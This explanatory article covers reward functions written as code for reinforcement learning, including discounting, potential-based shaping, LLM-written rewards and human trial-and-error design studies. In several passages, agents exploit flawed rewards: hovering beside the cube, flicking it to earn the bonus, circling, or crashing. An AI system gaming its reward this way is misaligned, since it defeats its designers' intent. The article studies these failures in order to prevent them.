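# Reward functions written as code: the size of the design space, and automated search compared with human design

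## What a reward function does and how it differs from the goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function returns a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In much of the work on robots, the reward function is a short program that an engineer writes for the task. It serves as a training signal, and the engineer hopes that an agent that scores well on it will also do what the engineer intended. Sometimes the agent scores well but does something else, and sometimes it never learns to score well. Most of the evidence on how to choose a good reward function comes from simulated robots.

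### A robot arm and a cube

In SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, a robot arm has to lift a 4 cm cube at least 2 cm off a table.

The *state* is what the agent has to go on at a given moment: the positions and velocities of the robot's nine joints, the position and orientation of the cube, and the displacement between cube and gripper. The *action* is the agent's output, which here means target velocities for the seven arm joints and torques for the two fingers. A *policy* is the agent's learned rule for choosing an action in each state, and in current robotics it is usually a neural network. The tutorial's *reward function*, condensed to five lines, looks like this:

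```python
def reward(gripper, cube, table_height):
    distance = norm(gripper - cube)
    reaching = 1 - tanh(10 * distance)
    lifting = max(0, cube.z - table_height - 0.02) / 0.02
    return reaching + lifting + (100 if lifting > 1 else 0)
```

Distances are in metres. The reaching term is close to zero when the gripper is 30 cm from the cube, about 0.24 at 10 cm and about 0.90 at 1 cm. The lifting term is zero while the cube rests on the table, with its centre 2 cm above the surface. It reaches 0.5 when the arm has raised the cube by 1 cm and passes 1 when the arm has raised it by 2 cm. At that point the reward function adds the bonus of 100 and the episode (one attempt at the task) ends.

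The agent does not simply chase the next number. As Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard setup, the agent adjusts its policy to maximise long-term reward, either a plain sum of future rewards or a discounted one. The discounted sum is the *discounted return*:

```
G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + ...
```

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for roughly 37% as much as the same reward received immediately.

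Summing rewards over time can make a sensible-looking reward function favour odd behaviour. Suppose the arm grips the cube with the gripper's reference point at the cube's centre and holds it 1.9 cm up, just short of success. Each step then gives 1 for reaching and 0.95 for lifting, so at γ = 0.99 an endless run of such steps totals 1.95 / (1 − 0.99) = 195 after discounting. Finishing the lift gives about 102, once. If episodes have no time limit, the best policy under these five lines therefore never finishes the lift. At γ = 0.9, holding the cube there totals only 19.5, and finishing is much better. A training run may never find this behaviour, but nothing in the program rules it out.

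*Policy training* is one full run of reinforcement learning under one reward function. At first, the policy acts more or less at random. The simulator simulates its actions, the reward function scores every step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. This cycle repeats until a budget of steps runs out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a preprint that compares methods for automating reward design, gives a worked example in which the task is to press a button and the budget is a million simulated steps for each reward function.

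### Sparse and dense rewards

The five lines above are a *dense* reward, which gives credit for partial progress, whereas a *sparse* reward gives credit only for success. The simulation package robosuite has its own cube-lifting task, whose reward can be set to either kind. In the sparse setting, the agent gets 2.25 if the arm has lifted the cube and nothing otherwise. In the dense setting, it gets up to 1 for bringing the gripper near the cube, another 0.25 for grasping it and another 1 for lifting it.

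The sparse version states the task well, but it is hard to learn from. An episode in robosuite lasts 1,000 steps by default, at 20 steps per simulated second, and an untrained arm can easily move around for all 50 seconds without lifting anything. Every reward in that episode is then zero, so an algorithm that learns from reward alone cannot distinguish an attempt that brushed the cube from one that never came near it.

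The dense version fixes this by rewarding near misses, but the designer must then decide how much to reward nearness and grasping, and whether either reward might lead the agent away from lifting. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a tension between rewards that are easy to optimise, which may bias the agent away from what the designer intended, and rewards that match the intention, which may be too sparse to train on.

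### Reward and fitness

Designers need a measure of the finished policy's performance that doesn't depend on which reward they chose to train it with. This measure is called the *fitness*. For the cube, it could be the share of episodes in which the arm lifts the cube 2 cm.

The fitness can itself be used as the reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a system in which a language model writes reward code, includes this as a baseline called "Sparse". On its 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, this reward is a yes-or-no test of success. Using the fitness is also in line with well-known advice from the field's standard textbook, cited at the start of *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues), that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve and not how. Booth and colleagues observe that practitioners seldom follow this advice (one of the textbook's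 own examples adds a bonus for exploration), because sparse signals can be so hard to learn from.

So which reward should a designer use? The question has a formal version, the *reward design problem*, which Ma and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*:

```
R* ∈ argmax over R in ℛ of  E[ F( A_M(R) ) ]
```

Reading from the inside out:

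- R is one candidate reward function, and ℛ is the set of all the candidates under consideration. For rewards written as code, ℛ is a set of programs, and a very large one.
- M is the environment: the states, the actions, and the rules by which an action changes the state. For the cube, M is the simulator.
- A is the learning procedure, with all its settings. A_M(R) is what comes out when A runs in M under reward R, namely a trained policy.
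- F is the fitness. It takes the policy and returns a single score.
- E is an average over chance. The policy's starting weights, its exploratory actions and the placement of the cube are all random, so the same reward can give a good policy on one run and a poor one on the next.
- "argmax" picks out the candidates with the highest average fitness. The symbol is ∈ and not = because several may tie.

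F scores the policy trained under R rather than R itself, so under this definition, evaluating each candidate reward requires training a policy. The formula also includes the learning algorithm A, so R* is the best reward for a particular learner in a particular environment. A different algorithm may have a different best reward.

Ma and colleagues evaluate the policy that training produces, whereas F in the original formulation measures how well the agent does over its entire lifetime, including the early period when it performs poorly. Under the original formulation, a reward that gets the agent learning sooner therefore also gets credit for the agent's better early performance.

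If ℛ contains the fitness-based reward, then by definition R* does at least as well as that reward. Whether R* can do strictly better is an empirical question.

### The hungry-thirsty gridworld

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built a toy world on a 6 × 6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food sits in one corner and water in another. These locations stay fixed during an agent's life, which lasts 75,000 steps, but vary between lives. The agent can move in four directions, eat, or drink. Eating relieves hunger for one step, but fails if the agent is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on every step. Fitness goes up by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and water contributes nothing to it directly.

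The learner uses Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally takes a random one. A reward function in this world is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers tried 3,240 such functions. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
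|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent spends nearly all its time in the top row, where the reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is thirsty than when it is not. Fitness is the same in both cases. Yet every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and many rewards beat it throughout the agent's life.

Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties close to that value helped. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the best one did, but they made staying watered so attractive that the agent ate less.

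An agent rewarded only for eating has to discover from rare successes that a trip across the grid to the water, where there is no food, makes its next meal possible. A small reward when its thirst is quenched helps it learn to make that trip early. Booth and colleagues, who reuse the gridworld with short episodes of 200 steps, say that learning algorithms can often manage with the sparse reward for eating alone, but many solve the task faster and more easily when the reward function also rewards quenched thirst or penalises hunger.

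Part of the advantage seems to come from allowing negative rewards. The worst of the three kinds of reward that Singh and colleagues compared is positive when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise. The researchers presume that it does worst because it can never be negative. The learner's table starts with estimates near zero, so if ordinary steps give a small negative reward, any action the agent has tried soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't, and it tries those. Without negative rewards, this push to explore disappears. A designer who changed the reward for hungry steps from zero to a small negative number would therefore gain something even without mentioning thirst. The thirst penalty adds a further gain, since the best reward also beats fitness-based rewards that can be negative.

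### When the fitness would be enough

All of this depends on the learner being limited. In their follow-up article, Singh and colleagues grant that a plain fitness-based reward would lead to a fitness-maximising policy given enough time, an unchanging environment, and an algorithm and state representation that guarantee convergence. Their agents' lifetimes are too short for that. Even if they were long enough, the reward that led to the fastest learning would still score best over the whole lifetime.

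Limits other than time can also matter. In the same article, an agent looks for worms at the ends of three corridors, where it can't see a worm until it is standing on it. The agent plans using a learned model built on the false assumption that its current observation is all it needs to know. With the fitness-based reward, it ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps because it got stuck going back to where food used to be. An agent acting at random ate about 60. With the best reward in the search, which was mostly for doing things it hadn't done recently, the agent ate about 409. More training would not fix the fitness-based reward's poor result here, because the problem is what the agent can see and model.

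In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied the limit directly by restricting how many steps ahead the agent could plan. They used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm. With a look-ahead of eight steps or more, no reward could improve on the designer's own objective. With no look-ahead, the agent acted at random and no reward could help. Between these extremes, a better reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

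The researchers mostly built these tiny worlds to exhibit the effect, so the results show that the best training reward can differ from the fitness, but not how often it does. Still, a robot arm with a limited training budget and a neural network policy is also a limited learner, so it is probably subject to the same effect.

### Why the reward is a program

The gridworld's four numbers fit in a table. A robot's state is a long list of continuous quantities that no table could cover, so designers write the reward as a function, [usually](#) in Python.

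Writing a reward as code makes it easy to read and edit. An engineer can go through the cube reward line by line to see which behaviour it rewards, and can change the 10 inside the tanh, replace the tanh with another curve, or add a line that penalises violent movement. Ma and colleagues show the same kinds of edit on a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. Successive versions raise one constant from 20 to 30, put the distance term into a bounded exponential form, and add a term for how fast the object spins.

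Code also runs fast. A simulator already holds the exact position of the cube, so the reward function only has to do a little arithmetic on it, and it can do so for a whole batch of simulated robots at once. Ma and colleagues train their policies in a simulator that runs on graphics processors, which they credit with speeding up policy learning by as much as a thousandfold. That matters when every candidate reward needs its own policy training. (On a physical robot somebody would first have to measure where the cube is.)

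A reward model is a function that researchers fit to data, rather than write as code, to predict reward. The data are demonstrations of a task or people's preferences between behaviours. When the model is a neural network, its logic is in the fitted weights, so an engineer can't fix it by changing a line of code.

The designer of a reward program has a precise objective and can test any candidate against it, but has no formula for producing the best one. How hard is it to find a good reward program? Does automated search find better ones than people do, or find them with fewer resources?

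## Why there are so many possible reward programs and so few good ones

An engineer who wants to improve the five-line cube reward can change its logic or its numbers. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, write the split like this:

```
R = f(r, θ)
```

Here r stands for the reward's components, or terms, and θ for their intensities. If θ also includes every other number in the program, it holds the reward's *parameters*. The *structure* is the program with its numbers left blank.

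The structure of the cube reward comes from four choices:

- Variables: the program reads the positions of the gripper and the cube and the height of the table. It ignores the joint velocities and the cube's orientation.
- Terms: there is one for reaching, one for lifting, and a bonus. Another designer might add a term for a firm grasp.
- Functional form: the distance goes through 1 − tanh(10 × distance), so moving from 2 cm to 1 cm raises the reward about 90 times as much as moving from 30 cm to 29 cm. A plain −distance would treat the two moves alike.
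- Stage conditions: the bonus applies only once the cube is high enough. The designer could also switch the lifting term on only after a grasp.

The parameters are the weights of the terms (both 1 here), the scale of 10 inside the tanh, the 2 cm threshold and the bonus of 100.

Ma and colleagues print a model-written reward for turning an object in a robot hand, along with later edits to its parameters and structure. One edit changes a parameter by raising a constant from 20 to 30. Two others change the structure, one by giving the distance term a new form with the same variables and the other by adding a spin term. The spin term has three parameters of its own (a speed threshold of 0.5, a scale of 5 and a weight of −0.2), and the same edit gives the two older terms weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Every added term therefore adds parameters that somebody has to set.

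The printed code also shows how easily a plausible term can go wrong, with two faults that would not stop the program from running. The first version adds the raw distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand gets more reward for moving away. The exponential form corrects this. The spin penalty has a fault that remains uncorrected. The penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5, jumps to 0.2 just above it, and then shrinks as the object spins faster, to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so a fast spin is barely penalized.

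### An illustrative count

Strictly speaking there are infinitely many reward programs, since a weight can be any real number and a designer can always add another term. A made-up case with tight limits gives a better feel for the growth. Suppose that a reward has exactly three terms, that each term reads a different variable from a list of 20, and that the designer picks every form, weight and scale from a short menu:

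```
3 variables out of 20                      1,140 sets
4 forms for each of 3 terms                4³ = 64
10 weights × 10 scales for each term       100³ = 1,000,000

total                                      about 7.3 × 10¹⁰ programs
```

One run of Eureka proposes 80 rewards, in five rounds of 16. If the run trains a policy with each reward, it tests about one in a billion of these programs. Testing all of the programs one after another, at one minute per training run, would take about 139,000 years.

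All the inputs are invented, and the total depends heavily on them. Adding a fourth term multiplies it by 1,700. The total also depends on how finely a designer has to set the numbers. If three values were enough for each weight and each scale, the million in the third line would drop to 729. The count leaves out thresholds, stage conditions and terms that use two variables at once, such as the reaching term, which uses the gripper and the cube.

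### How precise the numbers have to be

With no time limit, the cube reward's bonus of 100 was too small to make finishing the lift worthwhile. A simplified version shows how large a bonus has to be. The arm gets 0.9 per step while it hovers next to the cube, and a bonus B when it lifts the cube, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99, there is no time limit, and the arm keeps earning 0.9 per step while it gets ready to lift. Its two options are then worth:

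```
hover for ever            0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90
lift after n steps        90 + 0.99ⁿ · (B − 90)
```

With a bonus of 50, the bracket is negative, so the best policy is to hover forever, no matter how quickly the arm could lift the cube. With a bonus of 100, lifting is better. The threshold is 90, which appears nowhere in the program. It follows from the 0.9 and the discount factor, which is usually a setting of the learning algorithm. At a discount factor of 0.999, hovering is worth 900, so a bonus of 100 is too small.

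Even a bonus above the threshold can leave lifting only slightly better than hovering. If lifting takes 100 steps, a bonus of 100 brings the total to 93.7, about 4% more than hovering, and the agent has to detect that difference from noisy experience. A bonus of 1,000 brings the total to about 423. The bonus doesn't need a precise value, since anything well above 90 would make lifting clearly better, but the designer has to know that the threshold exists and roughly where it is.

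Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same fault in a robot footballer that gets an extra reward for reaching the ball. The accumulated reward for touching the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring. In the slides' other example, a bicycle rider with an extra reward for balancing may learn to go in circles if turning towards the goal risks a fall. According to the slides, carefully scaling the two rewards could fix this, but is tricky in practice.

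Some parameters need precise values. In the hungry-thirsty gridworld, only thirst penalties close to 0.04 helped. A model-written reward can also have sensible logic but fail because its numbers are wrong. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) reports that model-written rewards consistently produced better policies when an automatic procedure kept adjusting their numbers than when the numbers were left unchanged.

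### Paying for progress

Raising the bonus repairs the parameters. The designer can also repair the structure, so that the line at 90 disappears. The reaching term pays the arm for being near the cube, and pays it again on every step. Suppose that it paid for getting nearer instead. Let Φ(s) be the nearness in state s, which is 0 far away and 0.9 at the hovering position, and let a move from state s to state s′ earn:

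```
F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

At γ = 0.99, an arm that moves from far away to the hovering position in one step receives a reward of 0.891. Each step of hovering then subtracts 0.009, which adds up to 0.891 over an endless episode after discounting. Approaching the cube and hovering there forever therefore gives a total return of exactly zero, so any positive bonus for lifting makes lifting the better choice.

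The cancellation works for every path, as the discounted sum shows:

```
[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γ·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + ...  =  −Φ(s₀)
```

Every Φ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The first Φ depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose. The extra term therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

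This is *potential-based shaping*, and Φ is the *potential*. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states, and notes that no round trip through the states can bring a net gain. (The bicycle rider's circles are a round trip of this kind.)

If the episode ends, the Φ for the final state is left over, and it does depend on the policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore lists a potential of zero in terminal states as one of the method's requirements. For the cube, the reward for the successful last step is then the bonus minus 0.9. The subtraction only takes back the shaping reward the arm received on the way, so it is not a penalty for succeeding.

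Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward, in any environment and with any potential Φ, and every policy that is optimal under the new reward will also be optimal under the old one. They also proved that no other form of added term has this guarantee. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing input features for machine learning, restates this second result in full: for any term that doesn't have this form, there are an environment and an original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the term is optimal without it.

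This second half is about guarantees. The 0.9 reward for hovering doesn't have the safe form, but with a bonus of 100 the best policy still lifts the cube. That depends on the particular numbers, and with a different discount factor the best policy may no longer lift it.

The theorem rules out one class of mistakes through the structure of the reward, so avoiding them no longer depends on somebody getting the numbers right. But it is about optimal policies, and a training run may stop long before it finds one. For an algorithm like the gridworld's Q-learning, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding the potential to the learner's initial estimates and then training on the original reward. The learner therefore gets a head start from a good potential but sets off in the wrong direction with a bad one. In modern deep reinforcement learning, the guarantee also holds only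 under certain conditions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out when such guarantees still hold under common techniques like rescaling the rewards during training.

The theorem also assumes that the designer already has a reward whose optimal policy is the right one. That's easy for the cube, because the bonus alone is such a reward. It is harder for a task such as walking naturally, where nobody has a short formula for success.

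### Why trial and error is slow

An engineer can often see that a reward program is broken, but can't tell from the code how good a policy it will produce. Each test requires training a policy and yields very little information. Ma and colleagues point out that the fitness is a single score, with no information about why a reward worked or failed.

Because the terms interact, the engineer can't tune them one at a time either. In the hovering example, a bonus of 50 fails when the arm gets 0.9 per step, but works when the arm gets 0.45, because hovering is then worth only 45. An engineer who tried 50 first and ruled it out would have rejected a good value. However, halving the hovering reward also halves the signal that leads the arm to the cube.

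The results are also noisy. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the huge space that the learning algorithm has to explore. Suppose that policies trained under one reward succeed 60% of the time on average, and policies trained under another 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs. If the designer trains one policy under each, the worse reward scores higher about 36% of the time, assuming bell-shaped noise. Training five policies under each reduces this to about 21% but takes five times as much training. When a search picks the top score among 80 candidates, part of that score is probably luck.

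Whether a reward is good also depends on the learner. In the hovering example, changing the discount factor turned a good reward into a bad one. Ma and colleagues note more generally that the same reward can perform very differently under the same algorithm with different settings. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024) argues against looking for one universal reward, because the reward should suit the current policy and change as the policy improves. If that's right, a designer who keeps one reward throughout training may miss a better sequence of rewards, but searching over sequences makes the space even larger.

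### What makes the space smaller

Many of the programs in the count are duplicates of one another. Doubling every number that the reward function returns doubles every policy's return and changes nothing about which policy is best. In the illustrative count this removes little: if the ten weights are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then 841 of the 1,000 combinations of three weights still differ by more than overall scale. Potential-based shaping creates far larger families, since every choice of Φ yields another program with the same optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' result to the full set of changes that leave the optimal policies alone. (There are also measures of the distance between two rewards that ignore such differences.)

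It would be wrong to treat every such family as a single program, though, because a limited learner can tell its members apart. The gridworld shows how. In a task that never ends, subtracting the same small amount from every reward leaves the optimal policies as they were. By the equivalence with initial estimates, at γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.05 per step has the same effect on a Q-learner as starting all its estimates 5 points higher. This is where the push to explore that helped the hungry-thirsty agent comes from. Two programs with the same optimal policies can therefore train very differently. (In a task that ends on success, even the optimal policies are no longer safe. Adding 1 to every step's reward gives the agent a reason not to finish.)

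Variable names probably narrow the search much more. The robot-hand code has variables named `fingertip_pos` and `object_pos`, so a reader can guess that the distance between the two matters. A blind search has to find that out by training policies. Language models can also use the names. Ma and colleagues give a model the environment's source code and a task description, and find that it writes plausible rewards from variables like these on its first attempt.

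If the variable names are enough to narrow the list from 20 variables to 5, the number of possible sets of three falls from 1,140 to 10, and the total number of programs falls to 640 million. If three values for each weight and scale are also enough, about 467,000 programs remain, and 80 training runs would test about one in 5,800 of them, a far larger share than one in a billion.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that most of the reward programs in its searches are weighted sums of terms. This habit narrows the search further, which makes it easier if a good weighted sum exists. But if the task needs a different structure, the search may never find it.

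### Is the design space "vast"?

Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) write that rewards in code need precise logic and parameters "within a vast design space", and that this makes optimisation inefficient. Their paper, *R\**, describes an automated search that handles structure and parameters separately. (R\* here is the name of their method, not the best reward R\* in the formula.) The paper's lay summary adds that naive searches converge slowly and often miss good parameter choices.

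The space is certainly vast if one counts programs. But size alone doesn't make a search hard. What matters is how often the proposer hits on a good program. If a share p of its proposals is good, the chance that at least one of N proposals is good is:

```
1 − (1 − p)ᴺ
```

The chance of finding a good reward depends on the number of proposals and the share of proposals that are good, not directly on the total number of possible programs. With 80 proposals, the chance of getting at least one good reward is 98% if one in twenty proposals is good on average, and about 8% if one in a thousand is. The share could easily be much smaller than one in a thousand if the proposer picks programs blindly, but it might be much larger if the proposer is a person or a language model that understands the task.

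The need for precise numbers also depends partly on the structure of the reward program. The gridworld's thirst penalty had to be close to 0.04, the bonus for lifting the cube only has to be comfortably above 90, and any positive bonus works with potential-based shaping. A search that fixes a poor structure before tuning its numbers may therefore make the problem harder than necessary.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides a small piece of direct evidence on how often a language model writes a good reward program. It shows one round of a Eureka search on the button-pressing task from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The model wrote eight reward functions, with terms for goals such as reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it. All eight passed the checks before training, which in the paper's standard protocol cover whether the code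 parses, runs for one simulated step and returns finite numbers. The researchers then trained a policy under each reward function with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst never did.

The model is clearly better than chance at writing sensible rewards, since random draws from billions of programs would be very unlikely to produce a success within eight tries. But all eight programs ran, so telling the best from the worst required training a policy with each one.

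This is a single round on a single task, which the researchers chose as an illustration, with one policy per reward, so some of the spread may be chance. The spread also depends on the learner. The researchers left PPO at its default settings with a modest budget because a stronger learner solves several of the Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward. With such a learner, even the reward that scored 0% might have been good enough.

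## How people design rewards by hand

An engineer who designs a reward by hand writes some terms, trains a policy, watches what the policy does, changes the reward and trains again. Knox, Allievi and colleagues call this *trial-and-error reward design* in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). Eight research teams that had trained driving policies told Knox and colleagues that they had each started with a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms until the policy drove satisfactorily.

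Much of what a person adds to this loop comes from watching the trained policy act. Suppose a policy trained on the five-line cube reward learns to flick the cube into the air. The cube passes 2 cm for an instant, which earns the bonus and also counts as a success under a fitness that only checks the cube's height. An engineer who watches the video sees the problem at once, because "lift" meant "pick up and hold", although nobody wrote that down. The engineer can then make the bonus depend on a grasp.

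People also know things about the task before any training. Toromanoff and colleagues, one of the eight teams, calculated a desired speed from the traffic lights and obstacles around the car and rewarded it for driving at that speed.

Designers notice other requirements only when a draft reward violates them. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a driverless taxi for the share of the route it covers. A taxi that always stops halfway would then get the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers would prefer the taxi that cancels, but the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

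### Thirty people and four numbers

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 22 of them (92%) said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% called their own rewards suboptimal. The main text of Booth and colleagues' paper doesn't contain this figure, and it can't be a share of all 24 respondents, since 21 would be 88% and 22 would be 92%. Perhaps only some of them answered that question.

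Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward. The participants came from four US research universities, and most were PhD students. To count as experts, they had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could in the hungry-thirsty gridworld, where fitness counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry. They chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and the four numbers that make up the reward. The top ten would receive a $10 bonus.

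The participants tried about four different rewards each on average. Every available algorithm could learn from the fitness itself, so they didn't need an elaborate reward, but 97% of them added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

To check the submitted rewards, the researchers calculated the best policy under each one and compared its fitness with that of the best policy under the fitness-based reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16 (53%) favour the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts, and more training can't fix that.

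One participant's reward looked like this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the best of the four situations gets the most reward and the worst gets the least. At the water, the agent collects 0.3 on most steps. In the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used, the food can be nine steps away, and the agent gets thirsty again during about 61% of trips that long. It then can't eat, and loses 1 on every step until it is back at the water.

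Most participants (83%) graded situations in this way at some point, but only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main reason so many of the rewards were wrong. The same mistake makes hovering next to the cube worthwhile.

The experiment leaves out much of ordinary reward design, since the participants didn't choose variables or write terms. It also covers only one task and one hour. With more time, some participants might have noticed the fault, but a robot's reward can go wrong in many more ways.

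### Fitting a reward to one learner

A designer who keeps whichever reward works best is also adapting the reward to the learning algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfit* if it does better than another reward with the learners the designer tried, but worse across a wider range of learners, where a learner is an algorithm together with its settings.

They tested this in the gridworld with 5,196 reward functions, training ten Q-learning agents with each one. The score was the total fitness over 2,000 training episodes of 200 steps. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in the other three situations. In 1,000 further runs at each discount factor, agents with this reward avoided hunger for about 47 steps per episode at 0.8 and about 6 at 0.99.

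The rankings as a whole hardly agreed either. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It was 0.07 between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. Ignoring ties, a reward that beat another at 0.99 therefore also beat it at 0.8 only about 54% of the time. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each experience alters the agent's estimates, gave a tau of 0.11.

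The researchers then compared four algorithms, using 107 of the rewards that participants wrote. The highest agreement was 0.25, between PPO and A2C. For these two, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain fitness.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Each score in the rankings is an average over only ten runs, and noisy scores push tau towards zero even when the true rankings agree. The largest difference between algorithms also shrank in 30 new runs. One reward had originally kept agents trained with DDQN (a deep-learning relative of Q-learning) free of hunger for about 46 steps per episode, and agents trained with A2C for almost none. The new averages were about 28 and 3. The difference is still big, but roughly half of the original gap came from picking the most extreme result.

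To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. They retested all of these participants' rewards with standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least four hunger-free steps per episode with at least one of the algorithms. This test makes overfitting easy to find, because it ignores the algorithm settings that the participant had chosen and gives the discarded rewards several chances to beat the submitted one.

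It also isn't clear that the participants did anything wrong. The goal of the reward design problem is to find the best reward for one particular learner, and the participants' task was to submit a reward and a learner together. Reusing the reward with another learner, or using it to compare two algorithms, is a problem because it gives an advantage to the algorithm the designer had in mind. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

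### An audit of driving rewards

Published rewards have often been adjusted many times, but they may still have obvious faults. Knox and colleagues checked 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading venues, and examined ten of the rewards closely. For nine of them, they had to ask the authors for missing details. Several of their eight *sanity checks* can be done with some arithmetic on the reward, without training a policy. In the journal version, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2022), they also looked for missing considerations, such as passenger comfort or obeying the law.

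| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a style of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, as well as for outcomes? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
| Does crashing halfway earn more than staying parked? | Yes for 7 of 9 rewards |
| Does the reward demand safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old? | No for all 9 |
| Does the reward leave out something important? | Yes for all 10 |

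One of the seven rewards in the second row is for a racing game, where a crash matters less.

The reward from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how the arithmetic works:

```
reward = 1       × metres of progress
       + 0.05    × increase in speed (km/h)
       − 0.00002 × increase in collision damage (0 to 1)
       − 2       × increase in overlap with the sidewalk (0 to 1)
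       − 2       × increase in overlap with the other lane (0 to 1)
```

Take a route of 1 km at 60 km/h. In the crash, Knox and colleagues assume total damage and a car that has left its lane completely. Without discounting, the three outcomes are worth:

```
stay parked            0
crash after 500 m      500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 = 501
arrive                 1,000 + 3 = 1,003
```

The weight on damage would have to be above 501, about 25 million times its current value, for parking to score higher than crashing. Even with a weight of 502, a car that crashed on nearly every trip could still score higher than one that stayed parked, because a crash would be worth −1 and a successful trip 1,003.

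To judge how large the weight on crashes should be, Knox and colleagues calculate the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward. For the strictest of the nine rewards, that rate is one crash per 1.02 km, about 2,000 times their estimate for drunk teenage drivers. To match even those drivers, the CARLA reward would need a crash weight of about two million, because one crash would have to cancel out some 2,000 successful trips worth 1,003 each.

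There is a practical argument for small penalties. A car that has barely learned to steer will crash often, and if the penalty for each crash is in the millions, the best thing it can do is stay parked, which teaches it nothing about driving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but propose starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves.

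How serious the failures are depends on what the reward is for. The CARLA reward is wrong as a statement of what people want from a car, but it may be less bad as a training signal, since arriving still earns twice as much as crashing halfway. A training reward can usefully differ from the fitness, but the designer then has to state the goal somewhere else. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight rewarded a style of driving, and none of the eight explicitly separated this guidance from the goal.

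### What "human-designed" covers

Despite these faults, people have trained impressive policies with rewards they wrote themselves. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) credit hand-designed rewards with recent advances in robotics and games, including four-legged robots that cross rough ground, even though their paper, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, proposes an automated alternative.

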